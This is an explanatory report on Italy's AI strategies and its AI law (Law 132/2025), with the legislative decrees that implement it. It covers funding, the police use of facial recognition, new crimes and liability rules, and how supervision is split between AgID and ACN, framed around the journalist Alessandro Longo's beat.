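# Alessandro Longo's coverage of Italy's national AI strategy and AI law

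## Who is Alessandro Longo, and what has he covered?

Alessandro Longo, born in Taranto in 1976, is an Italian technology journalist who has reported on digital policy since 2003. He edits Agendadigitale.eu, an online magazine about the digitalisation of Italy's government and economy, and writes for two national dailies, La Repubblica and Il Sole 24 Ore. He regularly covers artificial intelligence. Law 132/2025, in force since 10 October 2025, made Italy the first EU member state to adopt a comprehensive national AI law alongside the EU's AI Act, as the law firm Bird & Bird noted in *Le norme italiane sull'Intelligenza Artificiale* (2025).

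*Alessandro Longo*, an undated speaker page from the International Journalism Festival, lists his subjects as telecommunications, the "digital agenda" (the programme for moving public services and the economy online), AI, cybersecurity, privacy and digital public administration. Italy later gave oversight of AI to AgID, its agency for digital public services, and ACN, its cybersecurity agency, so the new law largely concerned subjects Longo already covered. The page describes his work for both dailies as long-standing and weekly. It also mentions frequent appearances as an expert on television and radio, including on the main news programme of the public broadcaster RAI and the satirical show Striscia la Notizia.

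Longo also wrote a university textbook, *Intelligenza artificiale*, which several universities have adopted. Mondadori Education published it in 2020 and released a second edition in 2021. Both editions came out before ChatGPT and before the EU adopted the AI Act, so the book is evidence of his background in AI but not part of his coverage of the law.

He has run Agendadigitale.eu since 2012. In December 2025 its journal, *I Quaderni di Agendadigitale.eu*, still listed him as *direttore responsabile*, the editor legally responsible for what an Italian periodical publishes (Agendadigitale.eu, 2025). He also became editor of the online magazine Cybersecurity360 in 2018. The evidence that he still holds that post is weaker because it comes from the festival's undated page.

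These outlets have rather different readers. Il Sole 24 Ore, published from Milan by the 24 Ore group, is the newspaper of Italian business, finance and the professions, with about 668,000 readers in 2025. La Repubblica is one of the country's two big general-interest dailies. Agendadigitale.eu, published by the company Digital360, is a more specialised journal that has both scientific and journalistic status and relies on subject experts for its articles. It asks them to format references in American Psychological Association style and to cite earlier articles in the journal where relevant, which suggests a readership closer to academics and officials than to the general public.

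Alessandro Longo writes under his own name and also edits publications that carry other people's work, including Agendadigitale.eu. An article there about the AI law gives the view of whoever signed it, which may not be Longo's. Erik Longo, a law professor in Florence, is a different person.

### The AI Act and Italian law-making

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets duties for those who build, sell and use AI systems, according to how much risk the systems carry. Because it is an EU regulation, it binds companies and public bodies in every member state without national legislation. Each state must still name the authorities that will apply the Act and write its own rules on penalties, within limits that the Act sets. Bird & Bird count the creation of national authorities among the obligations that Law 132 meets. Other parts of the law are Italy's own additions.

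The government argues that those additions are needed because the AI Act covers too little. Alessio Butti, the undersecretary in charge of digital policy, told the daily Avvenire that the Act was important but dealt with only part of the subject, because it regulated technical procedures and risk assessment without going into ethical questions in detail. This understates the Act somewhat, since it bans certain uses of AI and requires some users to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights. But Butti is right that the Act leaves a good deal out. It does not change a country's criminal code, for instance, or the rules of its professions.

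An Italian bill (*disegno di legge*, or ddl) becomes law only once the Senate and the Chamber of Deputies have approved the same text, so if the second house changes anything, the bill goes back to the first. This happened to the AI bill, as the cover page of the Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025) records. Prime minister Giorgia Meloni and justice minister Carlo Nordio presented the bill, and the Senate passed it on 20 March 2025. The Chamber amended it on 25 June and sent it back the next day, and the Senate gave its final approval on 17 September.

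After parliament passes a law, the President of the Republic promulgates it and the official gazette publishes it. The Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025) is dated 23 September. It was published on 25 September and took effect on 10 October, after the usual fifteen days.

The bill's title translates as "Provisions and delegations to the Government on artificial intelligence". A delegation is a clause by which parliament lets the government legislate in its place. The Italian constitution allows this only on defined subjects, for a limited time, and under principles parliament sets in advance. The government then adopts a legislative decree, which has the same force as a law passed by parliament. A law of this kind can therefore be fully in force before some of its most important content has been written.

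In the autumn of 2025, Il Sole 24 Ore's *Intelligenza artificiale* commented on the newly approved Law 132 that any overall verdict would have to wait for the decrees. The first sign of them came on 10 June 2026, when the Council of Ministers (the Italian cabinet) gave preliminary approval to two legislative decrees under the law, according to Petroni (2026), in *Il governo vara i decreti sull'intelligenza artificiale. L'Italia prima in Europa*. The trade journalist Federica Meta (2026), in *AI, dal Cdm ok ai decreti*, described them as putting AgID and ACN at the centre, with new rules on security, work, schools and damages. Preliminary approval does not adopt a decree, which normally still goes to parliamentary committees for their opinion and then returns to the cabinet for a final vote.

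Butti appears at nearly every step of this story. *Dopo il Pnrr servono finanziamenti più stabili* (Cimmarusti, January 2026) gives his full title as undersecretary to the Presidency of the Council of Ministers with the *delega* for technological innovation. Italian uses the same word for a parliamentary delegation, but here it only means that the prime minister has handed a portfolio to a junior member of the government. Butti also heads the government's department for digital transformation.

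Butti's involvement began well before the bill. He issued the decree that set up the expert committee to update the national AI strategy, and the government presented the committee to the press on 9 November 2023, according to AgID's *Intelligenza Artificiale* (2023). In March 2024 Meloni thanked him for organising the government's AI conference, in the Presidency of the Council of Ministers' *President Meloni's video message to the event 'L'Intelligenza Artificiale per l'Italia'* (2024). When the committee's strategy for 2024–2026 came out, Butti said in a statement released by AgID that it was already supporting the government's work on national legislation. He went further in an interview with Astorri, in *Ora un campione italiano dell'intelligenza artificiale*, claiming that a good part of the committee's work had ended up in the bill. Butti thus commissioned the strategy, promoted the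 law and explained both to the press, which makes him a natural source for reporters on this beat, but one with a stake in the subject.

### How La Repubblica and Il Sole 24 Ore cover AI

The two dailies Longo writes for treat AI quite differently, judging by a study that the Hermes Center, an Italian digital rights organisation, published in July 2026. In *La rappresentazione mediatica dell'IA in Italia*, Carrer and Chiusi (2026) analysed 563 articles from the print editions of four newspapers: 211 from Il Sole 24 Ore, 200 from Corriere della Sera, 97 from Il Giornale and 55 from La Repubblica. The articles appeared between 1 May and 15 August 2024, with a slightly different window for each paper.

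The researchers coded the articles by hand, noting each one's date, section, page, format, headline and byline, the companies and institutions it mentioned, and the keywords it attached to AI. They also wrote a short summary of each article to identify its dominant frame. They take the term from the sociologist Erving Goffman and the political scientist Robert Entman, and use it to mean the angle that makes some aspects of a subject stand out and so favours a particular definition of the problem. An article on AI in the workplace, for example, might frame it as a matter of productivity or of surveillance.

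The results describe newspapers, so they cannot be used to characterize Longo or any other single contributor. The sample also excludes supplements and online-only material, including anything he wrote just for the dailies' websites in those months and everything on Agendadigitale.eu.

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, a day after the Il Sole 24 Ore sample ends, so Carrer and Chiusi are also wrong to present their sample as coverage from the months after that date. The sample mostly covers the period around the Act's final approval, which EU governments gave on 21 May (the study has 24 May). That was still a reasonable time to look for a debate about the Act, but companies had no obligations under it yet, and the Italian bill was more than a year from becoming law.

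The researchers mainly found that this debate barely took place in the four papers. The Act stayed in the background, appearing mostly as an obstacle to European innovators or a symbol of red tape. The papers also published calls for unspecified "rules" on AI, as if none existed. Business dominated the coverage. Articles gave concrete examples of benefits, often from the companies selling the product, whereas the risks they described tended to be hypothetical or philosophical. Copyright, which affects newspapers directly, was the exception. A quarter of the articles mentioned AI's effect on work, and only 3% mentioned its effect on the climate. The researchers found no voices from civil society. Hermes is a civil society group, so it has a stake in that finding, though this doesn't make the count wrong.

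Il Sole 24 Ore covered AI almost daily. Of its 211 pieces, 186 discussed AI expressly, and opinion pieces were especially common. Carrer and Chiusi say the paper presents AI as something to be managed through industrial strategy, compliance, training and regulation. They are most critical of its reporting on the state's own use of AI. The paper often ran stories about algorithms that would catch tax evaders or customs fraud but, in their reading, never considered that such systems might make mistakes or what protection people would have if they did. It quoted managers, lawyers, academics, regulators and consultants, but not the workers and citizens affected by automated decisions.

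The study's headline finding of "no debate" about the AI Act also seems too strong for Il Sole 24 Ore, if "debate" includes practical legal explanation. The study's own chapter on the newspaper cites an article of 1 July 2024 that examined the regulation and presented its requirements for human control and transparency as a safeguard against abuse at work. It also cites an article in the law and taxes section that explained what the Italian AI bill would mean for video surveillance in blocks of flats. The researchers acknowledge that the newspaper identified some concrete problems of law and governance more clearly than others did. The finding is more convincing as a claim about political argument over who gains power from AI and who loses it.

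Carrer and Chiusi found La Repubblica the most consistently critical of the four. It treated AI more as a political choice than as a technological destiny, and more as a source of conflict and power than of efficiency. But they found that it lacked factual reporting on how systems already in use were affecting people, as did Il Sole 24 Ore.

The evidence on La Repubblica is more limited, though. Its 55 articles are about a quarter of the number from Il Sole 24 Ore, and part of the gap may come from how the researchers collected them. They could browse a digital archive of Il Sole 24 Ore by day, page and article. La Repubblica had no equivalent for its old print editions, so they went through three months of paper copies at the Braidense library in Milan, which they acknowledge carries a higher risk of missing articles.

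## What did Italy's AI strategies promise, and was there money for them?

Italy published expert proposals for an AI strategy in 2019 and 2020, adopted a programme for 2022–2024 and followed it with a strategy for 2024–2026. The largest sum attached to these plans is up to €1 billion for a state-backed venture capital company to invest in businesses. The government announced that money 18 months before parliament wrote it into Law 132/2025. Such investments could not pay for most of what the strategies proposed. Longo wrote none of the documents and news reports discussed here.

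### The expert proposals of 2019 and 2020

At the end of 2018 the Ministry of Economic Development (MISE) appointed 30 experts to study the state of AI in Italy and recommend ways to make the country more competitive. They wrote their recommendations between January and June 2019. The resulting document, MISE's *Proposte per una strategia italiana per l'intelligenza artificiale* (2019), is 106 pages long. It opens with the argument that AI has enormous potential but needs direction, then covers the risks, global trends and European policy.

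A year later, in July 2020, the ministry published the experts' plan with 82 recommendations. ScaleUpItaly's *Italian AI National Strategy* (2020) reported that the plan put individuals at the centre and would "(hopefully)" increase public and private investment. A shorter outline followed in September. *Strategia Nazionale per l'Intelligenza Artificiale* (2020) has chapters on skills, data, making companies more competitive, modernising public administration and informing citizens.

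### The 2022–2024 programme

Mario Draghi's government, which took office in February 2021, soon started over on the national AI strategy. Its programme, available on the government's documentation site, Docs Italia, described Italy as having solid foundations but specific weaknesses, and concluded that the strategy needed a "radical update".

The cabinet approved the new programme on 24 November 2021. The ministries responsible for universities and economic development wrote it with the minister for technological innovation, and the Italian Government's *Strategic Programme on Artificial Intelligence 2022-2024* (2021) credits a working group of nine experts. The programme set six objectives and named 11 priority sectors in which Italy intended to concentrate investment. Its three areas of intervention were developing skills and attracting talent, funding advanced research, and encouraging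 companies and public bodies to use AI.

These areas contained 24 policies. In a press release from the Italian Government (2021), each minister stressed a different part of the plan. Maria Cristina Messa, the university minister, promised investment in young people, especially women, and better conditions for researchers coming from abroad. Giancarlo Giorgetti, then minister for economic development, wanted to close Italy's gap in developing and adopting new technology. Vittorio Colao, the innovation minister, mentioned support for start-ups that build tools for public administration, including investment through an existing innovation fund.

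The programme had probably not solved the problems it identified in talent and AI adoption by the time the next strategy arrived. CDP Venture Capital, the company now responsible for the €1 billion, cites figures in a later investment paper showing that more than 20,000 graduates left Italy in 2023, the programme's second year, and that only about 10% of the country's small and medium-sized companies use AI. Three years is a short time to change either, though, so these figures don't show that the policies failed.

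### The 2024–2026 strategy

The next strategy came from the expert committee that Butti had set up in 2023. TecnoAndroid reported that the committee had 14 members and that its coordinator was Gianluigi Greco, a computer scientist at the University of Calabria and president of the Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence. The full text came out on 22 July 2024, during the last year of the old programme.

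The committee's job was to help the government define national legislation and AI policy, according to AgID's *Pubblicato il documento completo della Strategia Italiana per l'Intelligenza Artificiale 2024-2026* (2024). The public could read the full strategy only when a Senate committee was already beginning hearings on the AI bill. The government may well have used the experts' work earlier, as Butti claimed, but outsiders had little chance to debate the strategy before the government drafted the law.

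The strategy groups its actions into four areas: research, public administration, business and training. It also singles out seven sectors for new uses of AI, which Il Sole 24 Ore's *The 2024-2026 Strategy* lists as follows:

- "made in Italy" industry, from traditional manufacturing to tourism
- the digital industry
- finance, including banking and insurance
- health
- education
- protection of the territory
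- privacy and personal safety

This list is shorter than the previous one of 11, but it still covers a large part of the economy, so it gives limited guidance on where to spend first.

The monitoring chapter in AgID's *Italian Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2024-2026* (2024) is only two pages long, compared with six for training, and no chapter deals specifically with funding. The plans for public administration did get a practical follow-up in AgID's three-year plan for public-sector IT, also for 2024–2026. According to AgID's *Artificial Intelligence*, that plan includes a chapter on how to introduce AI, with examples, good practices and ten rules.

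### Where the €1 billion comes from

In 2023 the government was discussing €150 million for AI. On 12 March 2024, Meloni announced a €1 billion investment fund in a video message to the government's AI conference in Rome. According to ANSA (2024), she said CDP Venture Capital, a unit of the state lender Cassa Depositi e Prestiti, was creating the fund. She also said the government was preparing a law to complement the EU's rules and stimulate Italy's "productive capabilities".

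Reuters reported that Agostino Scornajenchi, then chief executive of CDP Venture Capital, told the conference that the fund could raise €3 billion from the private sector on top of the initial €1 billion. Private money would then make up three quarters of the total.

Less than a month later, on 8 April, CDP Venture Capital (2024) presented a business plan that reserved the €1 billion for AI and aimed for €8 billion under management by 2028. The AI money was meant to strengthen young companies and help "national champions" compete abroad. In October, when it announced a collaboration with OpenAI, CDP Venture Capital (2024) said that the Ministry of Enterprises and Made in Italy was supporting the €1 billion of investment.

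Law 132 came almost a year later. Its article 23 authorises investments of up to €1 billion in small and medium-sized companies, start-ups and other innovative companies that work on AI, cybersecurity or the technologies that make them possible. CDP Venture Capital manages the money. The amount, manager and purpose match the 2024 plan, so this is almost certainly the same €1 billion. The law gave the investment a firmer legal basis but doesn't seem to have increased the amount.

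### What the money can buy

The €1 billion is for equity investment, so the fund buys stakes in companies with the aim of selling them later at a profit. Unlike a grant or a spending programme, it can help a start-up grow but can't pay for school courses, university posts or a hospital's AI system, except by investing in a company that sells one. "Up to" makes the €1 billion a ceiling, so nobody is obliged to invest the full amount.

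CDP Venture Capital describes what it wants to buy in an undated paper that already refers to the new Italian law, CDP Venture Capital's *Italia*. It lists three kinds of investment:

- **Infrastructure:** chips designed for AI, possible alternatives to graphics processors, processors for supercomputers, and tools for protecting privacy or generating synthetic data.
- **Models:** small language models adapted to Italian companies, and specialised models for images, new drugs and therapies.
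- **Industrial applications:** robots for factories, logistics and dangerous work, software for industrial design, and AI for intelligence, emergency management and monitoring land from space.

The preference for small models makes sense for a fund of this size and for an economy in which, by the paper's figures, more than four million small and medium-sized companies produce 70% of GDP. But owning shares in AI developers will only help the many companies that don't yet use AI if the developers make products those companies want and can afford.

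About €500 million of the €1 billion will go through a dedicated Artificial Intelligence Fund, which the paper calls newly established. (The paper wrongly says that the EU's AI Act allocated the €1 billion.) A brochure from CDP Venture Capital (2025) likewise divides the total into two areas of €500 million and mentions €120 million for technology transfer (turning scientific research into businesses).

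It is unclear how much of the €1 billion had reached companies by late 2026. CDP Venture Capital's *Relazione Finanziaria Annuale 2025* reports that the company approved €763 million of investments in 2025, 45% more than the year before. That total covers all its funds and every sector, not only AI, and it counts approvals, so companies may receive the money later.

One identifiable project is SophIA, a national centre for turning research on AI and cybersecurity into start-ups, which the company launched in September 2026 with an initial €27.5 million. According to Teleborsa's *CDP Venture Capital*, the money comes from both the Technology Transfer Fund and the Artificial Intelligence Fund, and the centre aims to support more than 20 projects over three years. Even if the whole €27.5 million counted towards the €1 billion, it would make up less than 3% of the total.

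### The dispute over funding

The opposition's main complaint was that the bill provided no money. The centre-left Democratic Party voted against it in the Chamber. The title of the party's dossier, Deputati PD's *DDL sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2025), lists missing resources first, ahead of weak protection for workers and sensitive data.

Some supporters of the bill were also concerned about funding. Manuelli (2025), in *Arriva la legge italiana per l'IA*, called the bill a step forward but warned that it might never be properly applied without dedicated funds, independent authorities and strategic direction. He proposed using part of Italy's defence spending for a national plan on AI with both civilian and military uses, and having state-owned companies drive the adoption of new technology.

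The government's answer was the €1 billion, which Butti pointed to in his interview with Astorri after the law passed. He said the government was also considering a new guarantee fund, through which the state would cover some of a lender's losses if a borrower failed to repay, making it easier for companies to get loans.

Butti is right that €1 billion is available for investment in companies. The opposition is also right that the law adds very little public spending, because it requires public bodies to carry out most of its provisions with their existing staff and budgets. The Senato della Repubblica's *Resoconto stenografico* (2025) lists the bill as linked to the annual budget package, but this is a parliamentary status and doesn't provide any funds.

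The €109 billion for AI that President Emmanuel Macron announced in February 2025 isn't directly comparable with Italy's €1 billion, because it consists mostly of pledges from private companies and foreign investors, many of them for data centres, rather than government money. A fairer Italian figure would include the €3 billion of private money that Scornajenchi hoped to raise. France would still be far ahead, but the gap would reflect where investors want to build more than how much each government spends.

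### Is there a strategy for after 2026?

As of early December 2026, the government had not published a successor to the 2024–2026 strategy. On 18 June 2026 it set up a new committee to write one, again with Greco as coordinator. The 13 members include Barbara Caputo, who was in the working group for the 2021 programme, this time for the defence ministry. The others include the president of Italy's National Research Council and several law professors, as Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Governo* reported.

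The committee can hold hearings with companies, universities, public bodies, unions and employers, and can request studies. Its members receive no pay or expenses and have signed a confidentiality agreement. Butti said the aim was to turn the opportunities created by Law 132 and the AI Act into "concrete development". The committee's term runs until 31 January 2027, a month after the current strategy's period ends, and the government can extend it.

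The steering committee of Italy's observatory on AI in the workplace has approved a strategy for 2027–2029, along with updated guidelines, according to Italpress' *Intelligenza artificiale e lavoro, approvate la Strategia 2027-2029 e le Linee guida* (2026). This strategy covers only AI and work.

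## How did the AI bill become Law 132/2025, and what does it do?

The AI bill took almost 17 months to become law, from the cabinet's approval on 23 April 2024 to the Senate's final vote on 17 September 2025. Some of its rules applied as soon as Law 132 came into force in October 2025. Others, including those on facial recognition by the police, needed two legislative decrees, which the government adopted in September and October 2026. None of the news reports cited here is by Longo, including Il Sole 24 Ore's report on the final vote, *AI, final go-ahead from the Senate*, which Carmine Fotina wrote.

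### From cabinet bill to law

Two of the law's best-known rules were in the bill from the start. In April 2024 Blitz quotidiano reported that the bill would create a new crime, punishable by one to five years in prison, for causing harm with AI. The bill also required parental consent for children under 14, and the newsletter Legge Zero asked in *Il DDL del Governo su IA, spiegato bene* whether they would need it to use Siri or Alexa. The final text doesn't settle this, because it still refers only to "access to artificial intelligence technologies".

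Other parts of the bill also changed before it became law. The cabinet's version protected works made with the help of AI only if the human contribution was creative, significant and demonstrable. The final law requires only that the work result from the author's intellectual effort. This standard is easier for artists to meet, but harder for anyone else to test. The final law also dropped a requirement to label AI-generated media with a visible mark, although the AI Act has its own labelling requirements.

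Parliament also expanded the powers it delegated to the government. The draft in Quotidiano Sanità's *Schema di disegno di legge recante disposizioni e delega al Governo* has a single "delegation" in its title, but by March 2025 the Senate was voting on "delegations". In June the Chamber dropped a rule that would have kept public-sector AI on servers in Italy.

The Chamber approved its amended version by 136 votes to 94, with 5 abstentions, according to Deputati PD. The Senate then accepted that version by 77 votes to 55, with 2 abstentions, as *Intelligenza artificiale, sì alla legge. C'è un miliardo* reported the next day.

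### The rules that applied at once

The text in the Gazzetta Ufficiale (2025) has 28 articles, which mix working rules with statements of principle. The rule that recurs most often is that a person must make the decision:

- **Health care:** doctors may use AI for prevention, diagnosis and the choice of treatment, but the decision stays with them. Patients have a right to know when AI is involved.
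- **Courts:** judges must interpret the law, weigh the facts and evidence, and issue rulings themselves.
- **Public offices:** officials may use AI to help prepare a decision but remain solely responsible for it.

The AI Act also requires human oversight, but only for "high-risk" systems, its category for AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and policing. The Italian rules cover simpler tools too. Their weakness is that they assign responsibility without ensuring that a busy doctor or official really checks the software's output.

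Employers must tell workers when they use AI that affects them. Lawyers, accountants and other professionals must tell clients, in plain language, which AI systems they use, and the work must remain mainly their own. The law's article on the professions sets no penalty for failing to tell clients, so enforcement will probably depend on the professional bodies and on clients who sue.

Children under 14 need a parent or guardian's consent both to use AI and to have their personal data processed as a result. Teenagers from 14 to 17 can consent to the data processing themselves. Italy had already set 14 as the age at which children can consent to online services processing their data, so the new requirement is parental consent for younger children to use AI.

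On copyright, the law confirms that AI developers may copy text and data from works they can lawfully access, unless the owner has reserved the right. Research bodies may copy for scientific purposes even when the owner has done so. Italian copyright law already contained these exceptions, but the new law makes it a crime to copy in breach of them. This is one of several criminal provisions that Fragasso (2025) identifies in a first reading of the law.

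The most prominent of those provisions is the deepfake crime. It applies to anyone who causes a person unjust harm by spreading, without that person's consent, images, video or voices that AI has falsified or altered and that could pass as genuine. It does not cover making a deepfake without spreading it, or sharing an obvious parody. The penalty is one to five years in prison. In most cases the police can act only if the victim files a complaint.

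AGI (2025) reported that Alberto Barachini, the undersecretary for information and publishing, called the crime a global innovation. This is somewhat exaggerated, because South Korea and the United States had already made it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. But the Italian crime is broader, because it also covers a faked voice in a fraud or an invented video of a politician.

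The law also lets courts impose a heavier sentence for any crime if the offender used AI in an insidious way, or if AI made the victim's defence harder or the consequences worse. *Gli attuali profili penalistici dell'intelligenza artificiale alla luce della legge n. 132/2025* calls this partly redundant because the criminal code already provides for heavier sentences when an offender exploits a victim's weakened defences or makes the consequences worse. The provision's main effect may be to signal that parliament regards AI as a dangerous tool.

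### What parliament left to the government

After the final vote, Alfieri described the law in *Lavoro, ricerca e diritti fondamentali* as a framework of principles that leaves many rules to the government. Article 24 gave the government 12 months to write the rules on the authorities' powers and penalties, AI training, police use of AI, further crimes and compensation for damage.

Some critics already saw the law as red tape. Butti told Da Rold, in *Butti*, that such criticism made him smile, because such a disruptive technology carried enormous risks and needed boundaries.

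Of the two draft decrees of June 2026, the one on police and liability became law first, although the government had presented it second.

| | Legislative Decree 160 | Legislative Decree 179 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Police use of AI, crimes, civil damages | Authorities, penalties, training, work, trade secrets |
| Draft sent to parliament | 24 June 2026 | 3 July 2026 |
| Date of the decree | 9 September 2026 | 7 October 2026 |
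| In force | 30 September 2026 | 23 October 2026 |

The cabinet gave final approval to Decree 160 on 4 August, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026). Parliament and other bodies therefore had about six weeks to examine 22 articles on some of the most sensitive questions in the reform. The standing conference of the state, regions and local authorities gave its opinion only on 20 July. Conferenza Unificata's *Repertorio atti n. 87/CU* (2026) leaves out the part of the draft on crimes and damages.

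Decree 179 came three days before the 12-month deadline. It mainly sets up the system of supervision, but it also has rules on education and work. When the cabinet presented the draft in June, Consiglio dei ministri's *Comunicato stampa del CdM n. 177/2026* (2026) described the aim of the training rules as critical literacy, meaning that people should be able to understand the risks of AI and interpret its output as well as operate it.

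It is less clear what happened to a separate delegation in article 16 of the law, on the data, algorithms and mathematical methods used to train AI. Neither Senato della Repubblica's *Atto del Governo n. 418* (2026) nor its *Atto del Governo n. 421* (2026), the two drafts sent to parliament, cites that article in its heading as its basis. Decree 179 touches on the subject by extending trade-secret protection to components used in training, as Studio Cataldi's *L'attuazione italiana dell'AI Act* explains.

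### Police use of biometric identification

The AI Act bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places, except in searches for missing people, victims of certain crimes and suspects in listed serious crimes, and in response to imminent threats to life or of terrorism. A country that wants to use these exceptions must first pass its own law. Italy's law is Decree 160, which therefore gives the police a power they would not otherwise have under the AI Act.

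The June draft met strong objections. Padella (2026), in *AI Act all'italiana*, warned that advanced tools without effective judicial control could restrict fundamental rights under an appearance of legality. He added that illegal surveillance in Italy already goes unpunished. Linkiesta's *Il decreto sull'intelligenza artificiale affida alle procure un potere invasivo sugli italiani* objected to the wide latitude given to prosecutors. The lawyer Stefano Mele raised the problem of processing biometric data before any crime has happened in an interview with Piccioli (2026), *Vi spiego tutti i rischi del trattamento preventivo dei dati biometrici*, and argued that national security should not be set against the protection of rights.

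The interior minister, Matteo Piantedosi, had promised in June that the system would not be a "Big Brother", Briotti (2026) reported in *Approvato decreto sull'Intelligenza artificiale*. But the government strengthened the safeguards after a warning from Brussels and a week of quarrelling between two coalition parties, Fratelli d'Italia and Forza Italia, according to Vinciguerra (2026) in *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto*. The changes introduced checks by both prosecutors and judges, ruled out a permanent biometric archive and gave the Garante, the data protection authority, a stronger role.

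The final rules treat live and later identification differently. With judicial authorisation, the police may use live identification to check the identity of suspects in crimes listed in EU law, or to locate them. In some cases they may also use it to look for fugitives, according to Studio Cataldi's *IA*. The decree forbids building biometric databases by collecting material from the web in bulk, but the AI Act already bans this for faces.

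At stadiums, marches and other places or events with particular security needs, the authorities may store images but may run facial recognition on them only after a crime. The system must delete the data after seven days. If entry requires a ticket, the authorities may also link images of faces to the identity details on the ticket.

Vinciguerra reports that recognition after a crime may only confirm the identity of someone already under suspicion, not search for a suspect in a huge archive of images. This seems hard to reconcile with the rule on tickets, since the obvious reason to link a face to a ticket is to identify someone the police don't know. The courts will probably have to decide how far such searches can go.

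Francesco Paolo Sisto, the deputy justice minister, told critics that "the machine decides nothing" and that the judicial authority always reviews the use of the system. Padella's objection was about who controls the police, not whether software makes the decision, so the first point doesn't really answer it. The second answers it only in part, because in Italy "judicial authority" includes prosecutors, and Sisto said that the roles of prosecutor and judge vary with urgency. The prosecutor running an investigation may therefore sometimes be the first check on it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that such a prosecutor was not independent enough to authorise access to people's phone-location data, so a similar challenge to this decree seems possible.

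### The new crime for high-risk systems

Decree 160 adds article 437-bis to the criminal code. The article punishes people who fail to adopt the security or human oversight measures required for a high-risk AI system, if this endangers life or safety. The penalty is one to five years in prison, or two to eight if state security is at risk. Unlawfully altering such a system carries two to six years, or three to ten if state security is at risk.

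The decree limits the risk that engineers could face prison over a missing document by requiring that there be a danger. Troccoli (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale, arrivano i primi reati specifici*, stresses that this danger must be concrete, so breaking a procedure is not a crime in itself. But nobody has to be hurt, so prosecutors may still have to prove what a faulty system could have done, which will often require expert evidence.

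Under an Italian law of 2001, a company can also face penalties for certain crimes that its managers or staff commit in its interest. Decree 160 adds the new crime and the illegal spreading of deepfakes to that list, according to Studio Cataldi's *Dal rischio algoritmico al reato-presupposto*.

Meta, which owns Facebook, sent two committees of the Chamber a list of problems and recommendations on the draft. Its *Dlgs di adeguamento della normativa nazionale alle disposizioni dell'AI Act* (2026) supports effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties but leaves open whether Meta counts as a provider, deployer or end user of high-risk systems. The question is fair, though Meta has an obvious interest in the answer, because the measures a company must adopt under the AI Act depend on its role.

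### Compensation for damage

People harmed by an AI system often can't see how it works, which makes it difficult to prove that someone's mistake caused the harm. Decree 160 tries to correct this, partly by letting claimants ask the court to order access to technical documents, including those on risk management and human supervision. If the other side doesn't hand them over, the judge can consider the refusal when deciding whether the claimant's account is proved.

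The court will also presume a causal link between a breach of the rules and the damage, which shifts much of the burden of proof to the defendant. NT+ Diritto lists two more advantages for claimants, who can sue in a court near their home and claim directly against the defendant's insurer.

Access to evidence and a presumption of causation were also the two main ideas in the AI liability directive. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022 and announced in 2025 that it would withdraw it. Italy has adopted on its own something close to what the EU gave up. This helps claimants in Italy but brings back the problem of companies facing different liability rules in each member state, which the directive was meant to avoid.

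The two Italian decrees may also conflict. Decree 160 helps claimants obtain technical documents, while Decree 179 strengthens the secrecy of the components used to train a system. A judge hearing a claim over a badly trained model may have to decide whether disclosure or secrecy matters more.

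## Why were AgID and ACN chosen, and does the law fit the EU AI Act?

The government chose AgID and ACN to oversee AI because both already worked on digital technology within the prime minister's office. Critics object to their closeness to that office, since the AI Act requires national authorities to act independently. Law 132 fits the Act better than the original bill did, because parliament deleted one of the two provisions the European Commission had formally objected to and softened the other. But the law still gives people who use AI at work some duties that the Act doesn't, despite a clause that seems to rule this out. Longo is not among the lawyers, officials and journalists quoted on these questions.

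### Who supervises what

The government's original bill already named AgID and ACN, as Legge Zero noted. Parliament kept them in article 20 of Law 132, and Decree 179 filled in the details in October 2026. Studio Cataldi describes the following division of work:

- **AgID** is the notifying authority. It decides which organisations may certify AI systems and checks that they stay fit to do so.
- **ACN** is the general market surveillance authority, which inspects systems and penalises breaches. It is also Italy's single point of contact with the EU.
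- **The Bank of Italy, CONSOB and IVASS**, which supervise banks, financial markets and insurers, oversee high-risk AI in those industries.
- **The Garante** oversees the sensitive uses listed in article 74(8) of the AI Act, which include policing, border control and the courts.

Under article 20, Agcom, the communications regulator, and the Garante keep their existing powers, according to *New Italian Legislation On Artificial Intelligence* (Liguori, 2025). Agcom's powers include supervising online platforms under a separate EU law.

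One company may therefore answer to several authorities. A bank that uses AI to assess loans and hire staff would deal with the Bank of Italy over the loans and probably with ACN over the hiring, while the Garante could investigate its use of personal data in either case. *Italia steps up efforts on the AI Act*, an Il Sole 24 Ore article signed "P.Sol." about the June 2026 drafts, warned of such overlaps. The drafts provided for a coordination committee in the prime minister's office and a technical working group at the enterprise ministry to manage them.

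### From certification to a fine

Software that ranks job applicants is a typical high-risk system under the AI Act. Its developer must manage the risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. The developer then checks its own compliance, signs a declaration, adds the CE mark and registers the software in an EU database.

No outside certifier takes part in this process, so AgID has no role in it. The same is true of most uses the Act lists as high-risk. The main exception is biometric technology such as facial recognition, for which the developer needs an outside certificate unless it follows recognised technical standards. AgID's role is therefore narrower than the phrase "notifying authority for AI" suggests.

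ACN gets involved once the hiring software is on the market. Under the AI Act, a market surveillance authority can demand the documentation and the data used to train and test a system. If these aren't enough to show whether the system complies, the authority can ask for the source code. If the software puts people's safety or rights at risk, ACN can order the developer to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days at most.

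The AI Act caps fines for breaching the high-risk rules at €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. The larger maximum highlighted by Il Sole 24 Ore, €35 million or 7% of turnover, is for practices the Act bans outright. The hiring software could be banned if it were meant to read applicants' emotions during video interviews. The Act prohibits emotion recognition in the workplace except for medical or safety reasons, and the Commission interprets this as covering recruitment.

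Il Sole 24 Ore reported that the EU's "digital omnibus" package postpones the high-risk rules to between December 2027 and August 2028. Until then, ACN can act against banned practices but not against a developer that neglects the high-risk requirements. The newspaper also noted that Italy might have to update its new rules before they were fully operational.

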